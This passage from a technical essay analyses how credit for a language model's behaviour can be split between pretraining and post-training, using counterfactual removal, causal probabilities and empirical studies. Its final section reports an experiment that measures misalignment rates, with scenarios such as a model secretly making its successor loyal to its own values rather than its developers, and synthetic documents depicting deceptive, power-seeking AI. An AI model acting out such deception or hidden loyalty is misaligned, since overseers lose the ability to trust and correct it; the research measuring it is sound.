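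A stage can also change how a model responds to later training while hardly changing its current behavior. For example, under the reweighting formula, this could happen if one base model gives a certain kind of response once in 10,000 attempts and another gives it once in 1,000, a difference few tests would detect. If post-training adds 7 to the log-odds of that response in both models, the first will give it about 10% of the time and the second about 52%. Someone comparing each model before and after post-training would credit nearly all of both rates to post-training, although the 42-point gap between the finished models comes entirely from pretraining.

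Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a small open model, and tested each one before and after fine-tuning. On MNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, the base model made no progress throughout pretraining, but fine-tuning later checkpoints generally gave better results than fine-tuning earlier ones. The model had evidently learned something useful for the task during pretraining that it could not use without fine-tuning. On HellaSwag, where the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, the base model did improve during pretraining, and fine-tuning added nothing.

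*No Second Run* (2026) describes the same problem at a larger scale, in the pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter model. It reports that the ranking of base models by score changed after post-training, and that checkpoints that seemed to have stopped improving still gained after adaptation. The developers therefore gave each checkpoint a small amount of supervised fine-tuning before evaluating it.

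An earlier stage can also harm the results of a later one. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares OLMo-1B after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. The base model kept improving between those points. After the same instruction tuning, however, the version with more pretraining did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to instructions, and about 2% worse on several tests of reasoning and question answering. Comparing the model before and after each stage would attribute an improvement to the extra 0.7 trillion tokens and the lower final scores to post-training, even though the developer could have had a better finished model by stopping pretraining earlier.

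Springer and colleagues explain the decline by arguing that longer pretraining makes a network more fragile, so a parameter change of the same size does more damage. The public checkpoints also differed in learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The researchers removed that difference by pretraining much smaller models themselves, and fragility still increased with longer pretraining. They did not find the decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

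How well a base model's test results predict its performance after further training depends on the test. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports only a weak correlation between base models' accuracy on standard knowledge tests and their scores on HealthBench, a test of open-ended medical answers, after instruction tuning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found a closer relationship, in which base models that could solve more problems when given several attempts at each generally solved more after reinforcement learning. That study used the same test problems for both measurements, which probably explains much of the difference between the two findings.

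The same thing happens between the stages of post-training. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways to fine-tune a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The method that produced the best scores before reinforcement learning produced the worst scores after it.

### Leaving a stage out

An obvious alternative is to ask what the finished model would have been like without the stage. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, make this precise. Training consists of many updates, each of which adjusts the network's parameters after processing a small batch of data. Let $\theta_K$ be the parameters after all $K$ updates, and let $\theta_K^{-S}$ be the parameters that the same process would have reached if it had skipped the updates in stage $S$. If $\gamma$ is any measure of behavior, the counterfactual effect of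 the stage is

$$\tau_S=\gamma(\theta_K)-\gamma(\theta_K^{-S}).$$

The imagined run still includes the later stages, but it recomputes their updates from the model's state in that run. So if an early stage prepared the model for a later one, the early stage's effect includes whatever the later stage could not achieve without it.

For the last stage, the counterfactual effect equals the before-and-after change, because nothing follows it and the model without it is the previous checkpoint. It is therefore fairly easy to remove stages from the end of the pipeline. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning and compared them with the production models, which had gone through every stage. The two versions were "remarkably similar" in how they handled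 ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and chances to cheat on a programming task, and in their responses to 50,000 prompts from real users. The team had expected stages such as reinforcement learning to matter more.

The team credits "the combination of pretraining and SFT". The experiment doesn't show what either would do alone, because every model in the comparison had been through both. The team also warns that the finding may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

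Removing an earlier stage takes much more compute, because every later stage has to be rerun. For pretraining, that means repeating all of post-training on a different base model.

### Estimating a removal without retraining

Zhang and colleagues try to estimate the effect from records of the original run, without retraining the model. Their method is easiest to follow for the simplest kind of training, in which update $t$ moves the parameters against the gradient $g_t$ of the training error by an amount set by the learning rate $\eta_t$.

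The first step is to write down how update $t$ changed the parameters:

$$d_{t+1}=\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=-\eta_t g_t.$$

This is exactly the difference between the actual model and one that skipped the update, at the moment after the update.

The second step is to carry that difference forward. If the parameters at a later update $k$ had been different by a small amount $d_k$, the gradient there would have been different too, by approximately $H_k d_k$. Here $H_k$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. The difference after update $k$ is therefore about

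$$d_{k+1}=(I-\eta_k H_k)\,d_k,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $d_k$ unchanged. Repeating this for every later update gives $d_K$, the estimated trace of update $t$ in the finished model. Later training may shrink the trace or amplify it.

The third step converts a difference in parameters into a difference in behavior. The gradient of $\gamma$ at the finished model gives the sensitivity of the behavior measure to each parameter, so one multiplies each sensitivity by the corresponding entry of $d_K$ and adds up the products:

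$$\hat\tau_t=\nabla\gamma(\theta_K)\cdot d_K.$$

Finally, the estimate for a whole stage is the sum of $\hat\tau_t$ over all its updates. The full method also accounts for momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, and weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero. Once the traces are available, estimating a stage's effect on a new test question takes only the third step and the sum.

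The estimates for two stages always add up to the estimate for removing both, because the first-order approximation replaces a curved relationship with a straight line. This does not show that training itself is additive. The method calculates each update's effect with all the other updates still in place. Suppose a behavior measure equals $a\times b$, where $a$ is 1 if one update occurred and 0 if it didn't, and $b$ is defined the same way for another update. Both updates occurred in the actual model, so it scores 1. Around that point, the measure rises by one unit for each unit of $a$ or $b$, so the method credits each update with 1 and the pair with 2. But removing both lowers the score only from 1 to 0, so the pair's true effect is 1. The estimate is wrong because it omits the interaction between the updates.

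To check the estimates, Zhang and colleagues retrained models with one of three stages left out. They did this for a network that judges whether celebrities in photographs are blonde (CelebA), a language model that detects toxic comments (CivilComments), and a network that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The behavior measure was the log-likelihood. The table gives the correlation, over test examples, between the estimated effect of each stage and its effect in actual retraining:

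| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Most of these are high, which makes the method useful for finding where in training a problem arose. In another CelebA experiment, Zhang and colleagues divided training into ten stages and estimated how much each had led the network to pick up on gender, which is correlated with hair color in the photographs. The network relied on gender less when they retrained it without the two highest-scoring stages, and more when they left out only the lowest-scoring one.

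The correlations don't establish that the estimated effects are the right size, which a percentage split requires. An estimate that was twice the true effect on every photograph would still have a correlation of 1. All three networks started from pretrained parameters, and the stages were successive rounds of later training. Nobody has used these experiments to estimate the effect of pretraining itself.

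Zhang and colleagues' theoretical analysis suggests that pretraining would be the hardest case. They derive a limit on the error:

$$|\tau_S-\hat\tau_S|\le\tfrac12\,L_\gamma D_S^2\,e^{2\eta\Lambda(K-\min S)}.$$

$D_S$ is the combined size of the stage's updates, $\eta$ is the largest learning rate, and $\Lambda$ measures how quickly small differences can grow during training. $K-\min S$ is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training, and $L_\gamma$ depends on how sharply the training error and the behavior measure curve. Doubling $D_S$ quadruples the limit, but the limit grows exponentially with $K-\min S$. If $2\eta\Lambda$ were 0.001, the exponential factor would be about 2.7 for a stage that began 1,000 updates before the end of training and about 22,000 for one that began 10,000 updates before. The factor is largest for pretraining, which begins at the first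 update and contains most of the updates.

The proof concerns a slightly different estimate, which adds up the updates inside the removed stage without accounting for how each one affects the others. The limit on the error is also a worst case, so actual errors need not grow with distance from the end of training. They did on CelebA, but on chest X-rays the estimate was better for the first stage than for the last.

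There is independent evidence that early changes are hard to trace. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) studied the effects of slightly disturbing a network during training. In fine-tuning experiments on language models, earlier disturbances consistently led to networks that were further apart, meaning that blending their parameters raised the error more.

The estimator treats the data in later batches as fixed, so it doesn't account for how reinforcement learning data depends on the model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, and a different base model would also have had different training data. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method can work for large models at all, because the Hessian calculations require so much computation.

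### Removal effects that exceed the total

Even if we knew every counterfactual effect exactly, we still couldn't divide the credit into percentages that add up to 100. In the four-model example, replacing the fourth model's altered post-training with the ordinary version lowers the rate from 69.1% to 10%, an effect of 59.1 points. Replacing the altered corpus instead lowers it to 16.9%, an effect of 52.2 points. The whole rise from the first model to the fourth is 68.1 points, so post-training would get 87% of the credit and pretraining 77%. Together, the two effects come to 111.3 points, or 163% of the rise.

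The reason is visible in the algebra. With $I$ for the interaction,

$$(Y_{11}-Y_{10})+(Y_{11}-Y_{01})=(Y_{11}-Y_{00})+I.$$

The 43.2 points that appear only when both stages change disappear when either is removed, so both removal effects include them. In log-odds the example has no interaction, so the two removal effects add up to the total. When the interaction is negative, the removal effects add up to less than the total.

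Epidemiologists have long dealt with this in the population attributable fraction, the proportion of disease that would not have occurred if exposure to a risk factor had been lower. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* quotes fractions for deaths from esophageal cancer: 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high body mass and 7.3% for chewing tobacco. These add up to 115.8%, before counting any other cause. The total can exceed 100% because a death that required both smoking and drinking counts toward both fractions, since preventing either would have prevented it. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* points out that this can be good news for prevention, because there is more than one way to avoid the same case. Similarly, for a developer who wants to get rid of a behavior, the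 87% and 77% are both correct measures of how much of the rise changing a single stage could undo.

Percentages can also fail to add up because they are shares of different totals. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, another 30% have one that triples it, and nobody has both, so no case has two causes. The standard formula gives fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, a sum of 54.2%, though the two exposures together account for only about 44.4% of cases. The formula calculates each fraction as if the other exposure didn't exist. For every 100 cases that would occur without either exposure, the first adds 20 and the second adds 60. Their shares of the actual 180 cases are 11.1% and 33.3%, which add up to 44.4%. Anyone who reports percentages for training stages has to divide by the same total each time.

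Removal effects don't always overlap. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) included several experiments in a single pretraining run, each with its own added data. It tested whether the data for one experiment affected the results of another, and found no evidence that it did. But these experiments targeted different behaviors within one stage, and two stages that act on the same behavior have far more opportunity to interact.

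### What to put in a stage's place

Zhang and colleagues define removing a stage as eliminating all of its effects. Removing pretraining would then mean post-training a network with random parameters, which initially produces only noise. With a typical amount of chat data, the network would probably never become a usable assistant, so pretraining would get the credit for nearly everything the real assistant does, good or bad. That answer is correct but does little to explain why one assistant gives in to users more than another.

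The result is less extreme when post-training is very large. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) fine-tuned randomly initialized networks on millions of worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. A 7-billion-parameter network with no pretraining reached 43% on the 2024 AIME, and a 14-billion-parameter one reached 51% on a test of competitive programming. These scores were 8 to 20% below those of pretrained networks given the same fine-tuning.

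One of their smaller models is a real example of removal effects adding up to more than the total score. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 90.1% with both pretraining and fine-tuning, 2.4% with pretraining alone, and more than 70% with fine-tuning alone. Removing fine-tuning lowers the score by 87.7 points and removing pretraining lowers it by between 15 and 20, so the two effects add up to more than 100 points.

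These experiments tested networks on the kind of problem they had trained on, so they don't show that an assistant could do without pretraining in general. They also don't remove pretraining's influence entirely, because fine-tuning data often comes from other language models, as Hassid and colleagues note, and those models were pretrained too. Pretraining with less than 0.1% of the original computation closed up to 84% of the remaining gap, so most of pretraining's measured contribution would disappear if the comparison were with a very small amount of pretraining instead of none.

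For most practical purposes, it is more useful to ask what would happen with a different corpus, and the answer depends on which corpus. The fourth model in the example gives in 69.1% of the time. Its corpus raises the rate by 52.2 points relative to the ordinary corpus. Assuming that post-training adds the same 3 to the log-odds, its corpus raises the rate by about 31 points relative to a corpus whose base model gives in 3% of the time, and lowers it by about 14 points relative to one whose base model gives in 20% of the time.

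In real comparisons, the effect credited to a base model also depends on which model it replaces. To isolate the base model's contribution, *Before They Can Solve* gave three base models identical fine-tuning on 16.8 billion tokens and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano scored 28.5%, its larger Nemotron 3 Super 53.1%, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 61.2%. Starting from the Qwen base model therefore adds 32.7 points if it replaces Nano, but 8.1 if it replaces Super. These gains also reflect differences in size and design, which would have to be held constant to measure the effect of the corpus alone.

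Epidemiologists must also specify a comparison condition, but they often have a natural one. For example, the usual attributable fraction for tobacco compares actual smoking with no smoking. Pretraining is more like body mass, which has no obvious zero, so someone has to choose a healthy level to compare against.

Even when leaving out a stage is feasible, researchers must decide what to do with the computation it would have used. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) compared midtraining followed by reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning alone, using the same total computation for both. The combination did 10.8% better on the hardest unfamiliar tasks. This is the effect of using part of the computation for midtraining instead of more reinforcement learning. Dropping midtraining without adding more reinforcement learning could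 give a different figure.

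## Necessary stages and sufficient stages

A counterfactual effect is a difference between two rates, so it describes a model's behavior over many prompts, but people often ask about a single occasion. If the fourth model in the example has just given up a correct answer, would it have done so with the ordinary corpus? If the first model has just kept its correct answer, would it have given it up with the altered corpus? The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a probability for each of these questions, and *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows when they can be determined from data.

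### The two probabilities

Write $x$ if a possible cause is present and $x'$ if it is absent, and $y$ if the behavior occurs and $y'$ if it doesn't. A subscript marks a supposition, so $y'_{x'}$ means that the behavior would not occur if the cause were absent, and $y_x$ that it would occur if the cause were present. The probability of necessity is

$$PN=P(y'_{x'}\mid x,y),$$

the probability that the behavior would have been absent without the cause, given that both in fact occurred. The probability of sufficiency is

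$$PS=P(y_x\mid x',y'),$$

the probability that the cause would have produced the behavior, given that both were in fact absent.

Two assumptions make these easy to calculate. One is that there is no confounding, meaning that the cases with and without the cause are otherwise comparable. A four-model experiment satisfies this, because the researchers choose the stages and give every model the same prompts. The other is that the cause never prevents the behavior in a case where it would otherwise have occurred. If $p_1$ is the behavior rate with the cause and $p_0$ the rate without it, then every case counted in $p_0$ is also in $p_1$, and the cause makes the difference in a share $p_1-p_0$ of all cases. Hence

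$$PN=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1},\qquad PS=\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

In the four-model example, necessity starts from the fourth model and takes one alteration away, while sufficiency starts from the first model and adds one:

| | Probability of necessity | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Altered corpus | (69.1 − 16.9) / 69.1 = 75.5% | (10 − 1) / 99 = 9.1% |
| Altered post-training | (69.1 − 10) / 69.1 = 85.5% | (16.9 − 1) / 99 = 16.1% |
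| Sum | 161% | 25% |

Whether a stage is sufficient depends heavily on the other stages. Adding the altered corpus to a model with the altered post-training is enough in 62.8% of the cases where that model held firm (52.2 / 83.1), compared with 9.1% when post-training is ordinary.

Necessity depends only on the ratio of the two rates and exceeds 50% when that ratio is above 2. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a ratio of 2 as a threshold for legal responsibility. Here the ratios are 4.1 for the corpus and 6.9 for post-training, so a court applying this rule would find each responsible.

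The no-prevention assumption may well be false for a language model. Post-training that rewards agreement might make a model give in to users more often overall but hold firm on a few prompts where it used to give in. If the assumption is false, the formulas give only lower limits. Tian and Pearl's upper limits allow either necessity in the example to be as high as 100%, but the sufficiencies can be no higher than 10.1% and 17.1%.

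Researchers can check this assumption more directly for language models than for people, because they can give the same prompt to all four models but can't observe the same patient both with and without an exposure. If the models always output their most probable token, researchers can count the prompts on which an added alteration stops the behavior. If the models sample tokens at random, two runs of the same model may differ, and it is less clear what "the same occasion" would be for a different model.

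### Why the percentages don't add up to 100

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, sort cases by how the outcome depends on each of two causes. They also derive limits on how common each pattern can be, given the four rates and the no-prevention assumption. Applied to 1,000 prompts in the four-model example, their formulas give these numbers:

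| When the model gives in | Prompts out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Only if both stages are altered | 432 to 522 |
| If either stage is altered | 0 to 90 |
| If the corpus is altered, whatever the post-training | 0 to 90 |
| If post-training is altered, whatever the corpus | 69 to 159 |
| Always | 10 |
| Never | 309 |

The counts are ranges because the four rates don't show whether the models give in on the same prompts. The second model, which has only the altered corpus, gives in on 100 prompts, and the third, which has only the altered post-training, gives in on 169. If they share only the 10 prompts on which every model gives in, there are no prompts for which each alteration is enough on its own, and 432 need both. If the third model gives in on all 100 of the second model's prompts, each alteration is enough on its own for 90 prompts, and 522 need both.

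The fourth model gives in on 691 prompts. At either end of the ranges, the altered corpus is necessary on 522 of them and the altered post-training on 591. These add up to 1,113, or 161% of 691, because the sum counts twice every prompt on which both alterations are necessary. It also leaves out the prompts on which neither is necessary. The two shares would add up to 100% only if as many prompts were left out as were counted twice.

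Sufficiency is measured on the 990 prompts where the first model holds firm. The altered corpus alone would be enough to make the model give way on 90 of them, and the altered post-training alone on 159. These sum to only 25%, because neither stage gets credit for the prompts that need both alterations or for the 309 on which even the fourth model holds firm. Changing the scale would not bring either sum to 100%. The stages in this example are exactly additive in log-odds, but these probabilities are calculated by counting prompts, and both stages mattered on many of them.

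In the table's terms, the interaction of 43.2 points is the share of prompts that need both alterations minus the share for which either is enough. An interaction of zero therefore doesn't show that the stages act separately, since 200 prompts of one kind and 200 of the other would cancel out.

### The patterns in real models

Mathematics is a fairly clear case in which a model needs both pretraining and adaptation. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, adapted several versions of open models to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using prompts, fine-tuning and small add-on networks. With the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, their best accuracy was 67.6% starting from the pretrained network and 1.1% starting from random parameters. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models in their main experiment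 scored between 2.6% and 29.6%, so pretraining alone wasn't enough.

The amount of training can change which stages are sufficient. Hassid and colleagues' smaller model solved most MATH-500 problems after fine-tuning without pretraining, so post-training alone was sufficient for those problems.

Whether a stage is sufficient also depends on the comparison. Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, for example, has to come from post-training. If we compare the actual pretraining corpus with another ordinary corpus, post-training alone is sufficient, because the model would presumably learn the syntax either way. If we compare it with no pretraining, the model probably needs both stages to use a tool sensibly.

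Duplicate causes are likely wherever developers put similar data into two stages, as the Olmo and K2 teams did with instruction-following examples. Suppose that either set of examples would have taught the model to answer a question instead of continuing it. Removing only one set would then leave the behavior unchanged, so each set's removal effect and probability of necessity would be zero. Removing both sets would show that the model learned the behavior from them.

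### Parts of a sufficient set

Philosophers and lawyers have long struggled with duplicate causes. The philosopher J. L. Mackie began from an ordinary house fire that investigators blame on a short-circuit. As Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, points out, the short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, which could have started in some other way, nor was it sufficient, because without flammable material nearby nothing would have burned. But the short-circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were together sufficient, and the rest of that set would not have been sufficient without the short-circuit. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. In symbols, the result occurs if and only if

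$$(A \text{ and } X)\ \text{or}\ Y,$$

where $A$ is the short-circuit, $X$ is everything else in its set and $Y$ covers all the other ways a fire could start.

Both changes fit this description on prompts where the behavior requires both. Each is a necessary part of a set of conditions that also includes the other change, the prompt and the rest of the training. Calling one "the cause" and the other a background condition would reflect the speaker's interests rather than a difference in how the two produced the behavior.

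Mackie's account is less decisive when either of two factors would have been enough. In one of his examples, two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same moment. Saying that one bullet caused the death normally implies that no other set of conditions sufficient for the death was present, but the other bullet was part of such a set. Mackie accepts that neither bullet then counts as the cause, because we do hesitate to say that either one caused the death, and he leaves us free to adopt a rule that counts both.

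The legal scholar Richard Wright adopted such a rule in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under his NESS test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that were actually present. Take a set that includes one bullet and the man's position but leaves out the other bullet. The set is sufficient for death, but it would not be without that bullet. The same reasoning applies to the other bullet, so both are causes. Under the usual legal test, a defendant's conduct is a cause only if the harm would not have occurred without it, which would clear both shooters. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, treat that test as a corollary of NESS that works only if there are no duplicate causes.

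For training stages, this means that a removal effect of zero doesn't prove that a stage played no part. Unlike simultaneous bullets, stages also happen in order. A network that already gives the right kind of response a high probability changes little when it trains on more examples of it. If midtraining has fully taught a model to answer questions, later fine-tuning examples may teach it nothing more about answering them, even though they would have taught it the same thing if midtraining hadn't. This is closer to another of Mackie's cases, in which two gang members commit a crime and their boss would have sent others if they hadn't. The two who acted still caused the crime. Measuring the model before and after each stage would correctly credit midtraining here, whereas removing midtraining would show no effect.

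Neither account gives percentages, because a stage either belongs to a sufficient set in the required way or it doesn't. Pretraining will meet that condition for almost anything an assistant does.

### Recovering an assistant by prompting

If pretraining were sufficient for assistant behavior, it should be possible to get that behavior from a base model without changing its parameters. Askell and colleagues made an early attempt in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), using a prompt of fourteen conversations. The prompt improved scores on tests of harmful behavior, although none of its conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reduced the prompt to a set of rules and three sample answers, a method called URIAL, and found that this greatly narrowed the gap between base models and their chat versions.

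Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether a prompted base model could not only give good answers but also reproduce those of a particular chat model. They tested 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models on 434 questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. On both sets, the URIAL prompt closed about 70% of the gap in helpfulness between the Llama base model and the chat model, as rated by GPT-4 on a 5-point scale. The base model's score rose from 2.21 to 4.00 on the controversial questions, where the chat model scored 4.78, and from 3.08 to 4.34 on the open-ended requests, where the chat model scored 4.94.

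They measured how similar two answers were by dividing the number of distinct word stems found in both by the number found in either. They sampled five answers from the base model and kept the one most similar to the chat model's. Three changes brought the answers closer: using the chat model's own answers as examples, choosing examples from similar questions, and adding a short summary of the chat model's answer to the question being asked. With the summaries, the similarity reached 0.33 on the open-ended questions and 0.31 on the controversial ones. Pairs of the chat model's own answers averaged 0.34 and 0.36, respectively.

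Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training captures useful behavior of the base model without extending it. The comparison favors the base model because it compares its best of five attempts with an average. The summaries also gave the base model part of the content it was supposed to supply. The helpfulness scores are better evidence of what pretraining made available, since the URIAL prompt contained no information about the chat model's answers.

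Prompting works less well on harder tests. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested base models prompted with URIAL on MT-Bench, which scores an answer and a follow-up answer out of 10. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model came close to its chat version, with 7.11 against 7.20. But the base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50, against 8.99 for its chat version, and most of that difference came from the follow-up question, where it scored 5.04 against 9.03. This was partly because URIAL contains no follow-up questions. Adding some raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, but its chat version scored 7.73.

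A base model may need very little prompting to answer at all. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) reports the surprising finding that a standard chat format was enough to make a small Llama 2 base model respond sensibly to users. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL, as long as the software always chose the most probable token and penalized repetition. The chat version did well under a much wider range of settings. Fine-tuning had made good answers likely enough to appear even with random sampling, while the base model depended on the sampling rule to produce them.

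Newer work tries to measure how much selection a base model needs. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) repeats an experiment in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model writes most of an answer, but an 8-billion-parameter chat model supplies a word whenever the base model gives no next word a high probability. A few stylistic words were enough to make the large model's output about as predictable as a chat model's. However, a post-trained model chose those words, which weakens the result as evidence that pretraining is sufficient.

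Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the required selection in bits. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}(P_\theta)\ge\delta\},$$

the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can use the model. The program might contain a compressed prompt, training examples or a small set of additional parameters. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K. They used a version of the model from before midtraining, so the result can't be due to instruction-following examples added there. Getting the best possible score from the 7-billion-parameter model after pretraining took about 5 million bits, but after post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training had therefore put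 into the network most of what the longer programs had to supply.

These lengths show how little has to be added to a pretrained model to bring out an ability, but they don't measure the addition's share of credit for the resulting behavior. Although a few hundred bytes are tiny next to the terabytes of pretraining data, a single bit could switch a model between helping with every request and refusing every request. The lengths also leave out the software libraries and the search that found the program, and they are only upper limits, because nobody can be sure that a program is the shortest.

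A prompt selects among the base model's possible responses, as post-training does. In Mackie's terms, the studies suggest that ordinary assistant behavior occurs when

$$(\text{pretraining and a suitable prompt})\ \text{or}\ (\text{pretraining and post-training}).$$

Pretraining appears in both sets, while the prompt and post-training can partly replace each other. The evidence for this is strongest for answering questions helpfully. There is much less evidence on whether a prompted base model would keep its values under pressure or over a long task, where post-training may have effects that no short prompt can produce.

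### How both claims can be true

Suppose a user tells an assistant about feeling overwhelmed at work and gets good advice. One person says that pretraining was enough to produce the advice, and another says that the assistant would not have given it without post-training. The first person may mean that the base model would have given similar advice if the prompt had also included a few sample conversations. The second may mean that the base model, given only the user's message, would have continued the message instead of answering it. Read this way, the two claims are compatible because they are about different prompts.

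Mackie explains such cases by saying that a causal claim is relative to a field, the range of cases within which the cause is supposed to make a difference. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man has skin cancer now and didn't before, but not why he has it when other men with the same exposure don't. Similarly, someone comparing assistants with the same post-training will look for the cause of their differences in pretraining, while someone comparing an assistant with its own base model can only find the cause in post-training.

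Both claims can even be true of the same, unchanged prompt. On at least 432 of the 1,000 prompts in the example, the altered corpus was enough given the altered post-training, but the model would not have shown the behavior without that post-training. The claims conflict only if "enough" means that pretraining would have produced the behavior on the same prompt with no post-training at all. Giving the base model the user's exact message and measuring how often it responds in the same way would settle that disagreement.

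## When the effect of one stage depends on the other

Several groups have put two or more small base models through identical post-training to see whether its effect depends on the earlier training. Some found sign reversals, in which a change that made a behavior more common under one condition made it less common under another. The interaction in the four-model example disappears when the rates are converted to log-odds, but a sign reversal remains on any scale that keeps the rates in the same order.

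### Pretraining on documents about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave, a worry that the AI Futures Project had played down. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained them on another 50 billion. They trained one model on the unfiltered text and another on a version with most of the documents about AI removed. They trained two more on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI behaved well in one model's synthetic documents (called "aligned" here) and badly in the other's ("misaligned"). Both sets included imitation research papers, news articles and science fiction.

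The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The misalignment rate is the share of misaligned choices, averaged over four wordings of the prompt and both orders of the answers. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effects generalize.

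All four models then went through the same post-training, which closely followed the Olmo 3 recipe: supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 270,000 pairs of responses. Both datasets included safety examples. These are the misalignment rates on the article questions, with no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) for the post-trained models:

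| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | −9.8 |
| Unfiltered + aligned documents | 9.2% | 13.2% | +4.0 |
| Unfiltered + misaligned documents | 50.8% | 26.9% | −23.9 |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | −0.1 |

With the unfiltered text as the comparison condition, the aligned documents lower the rate by 35.5 points before post-training and by 21.7 points after it. The interaction is therefore

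$$(13.2-34.9)-(9.2-44.7)=13.8\text{ points}.$$

For the misaligned documents, it is

$$(26.9-34.9)-(50.8-44.7)=-14.1\text{ points}.$$

Two effects in the table change sign depending on the other stage. Post-training made the unfiltered model less misaligned but made the model trained on aligned documents more misaligned. The misaligned documents raised the misalignment rate by 6.1 points in the base model but lowered it by 8.0 points in the post-trained one.

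### Why a change of scale doesn't help

Let $f$ be any scale that preserves order, so that $f(a)<f(b)$ whenever $a<b$. Then

$$f(13.2)-f(9.2)>0>f(34.9)-f(44.7).$$

If the stages were additive on this scale, post-training would have the same effect on both models, but its effect is positive for one and negative for the other. In log-odds, for example, post-training adds 0.41 to the model with aligned documents and subtracts 0.41 from the unfiltered model. The same argument applies to the misaligned documents, whose effect is positive before post-training and negative after it.

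Whether this post-training makes a model safer therefore depends on the corpus. Its two effects, −9.8 and +4.0 points, average to −2.9, but neither model changed by that amount. A percentage is also hard to interpret as a share of credit when a contribution can change sign.

Post-training's effect may have reversed simply because it moved every model part of the way toward the same rate, lowering the rates of models that started above it and raising the rates of those that started below. A target of 19.5%, with post-training closing 39% of the distance, reproduces the results for the unfiltered model and the one with aligned documents. This fit is weak evidence for the rule, because two adjustable numbers were chosen to match two results. The same rule predicts 38.6% for the model with misaligned documents, which ended at 26.9%. That model started above the unfiltered one and finished below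 it, which no rule that gives higher final rates to models with higher base rates can explain. The two models must have differed in some way that their base rates didn't reveal and that affected their response to post-training.

Tice and colleagues say the rate rose in the model with aligned documents because of a mismatch in the data. Their synthetic documents were about AI deception and power-seeking, while the safety examples in post-training were mostly about toxic content and dangerous user requests. Post-training aimed at power-seeking might not have raised the rate.

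### How far to trust the reversals

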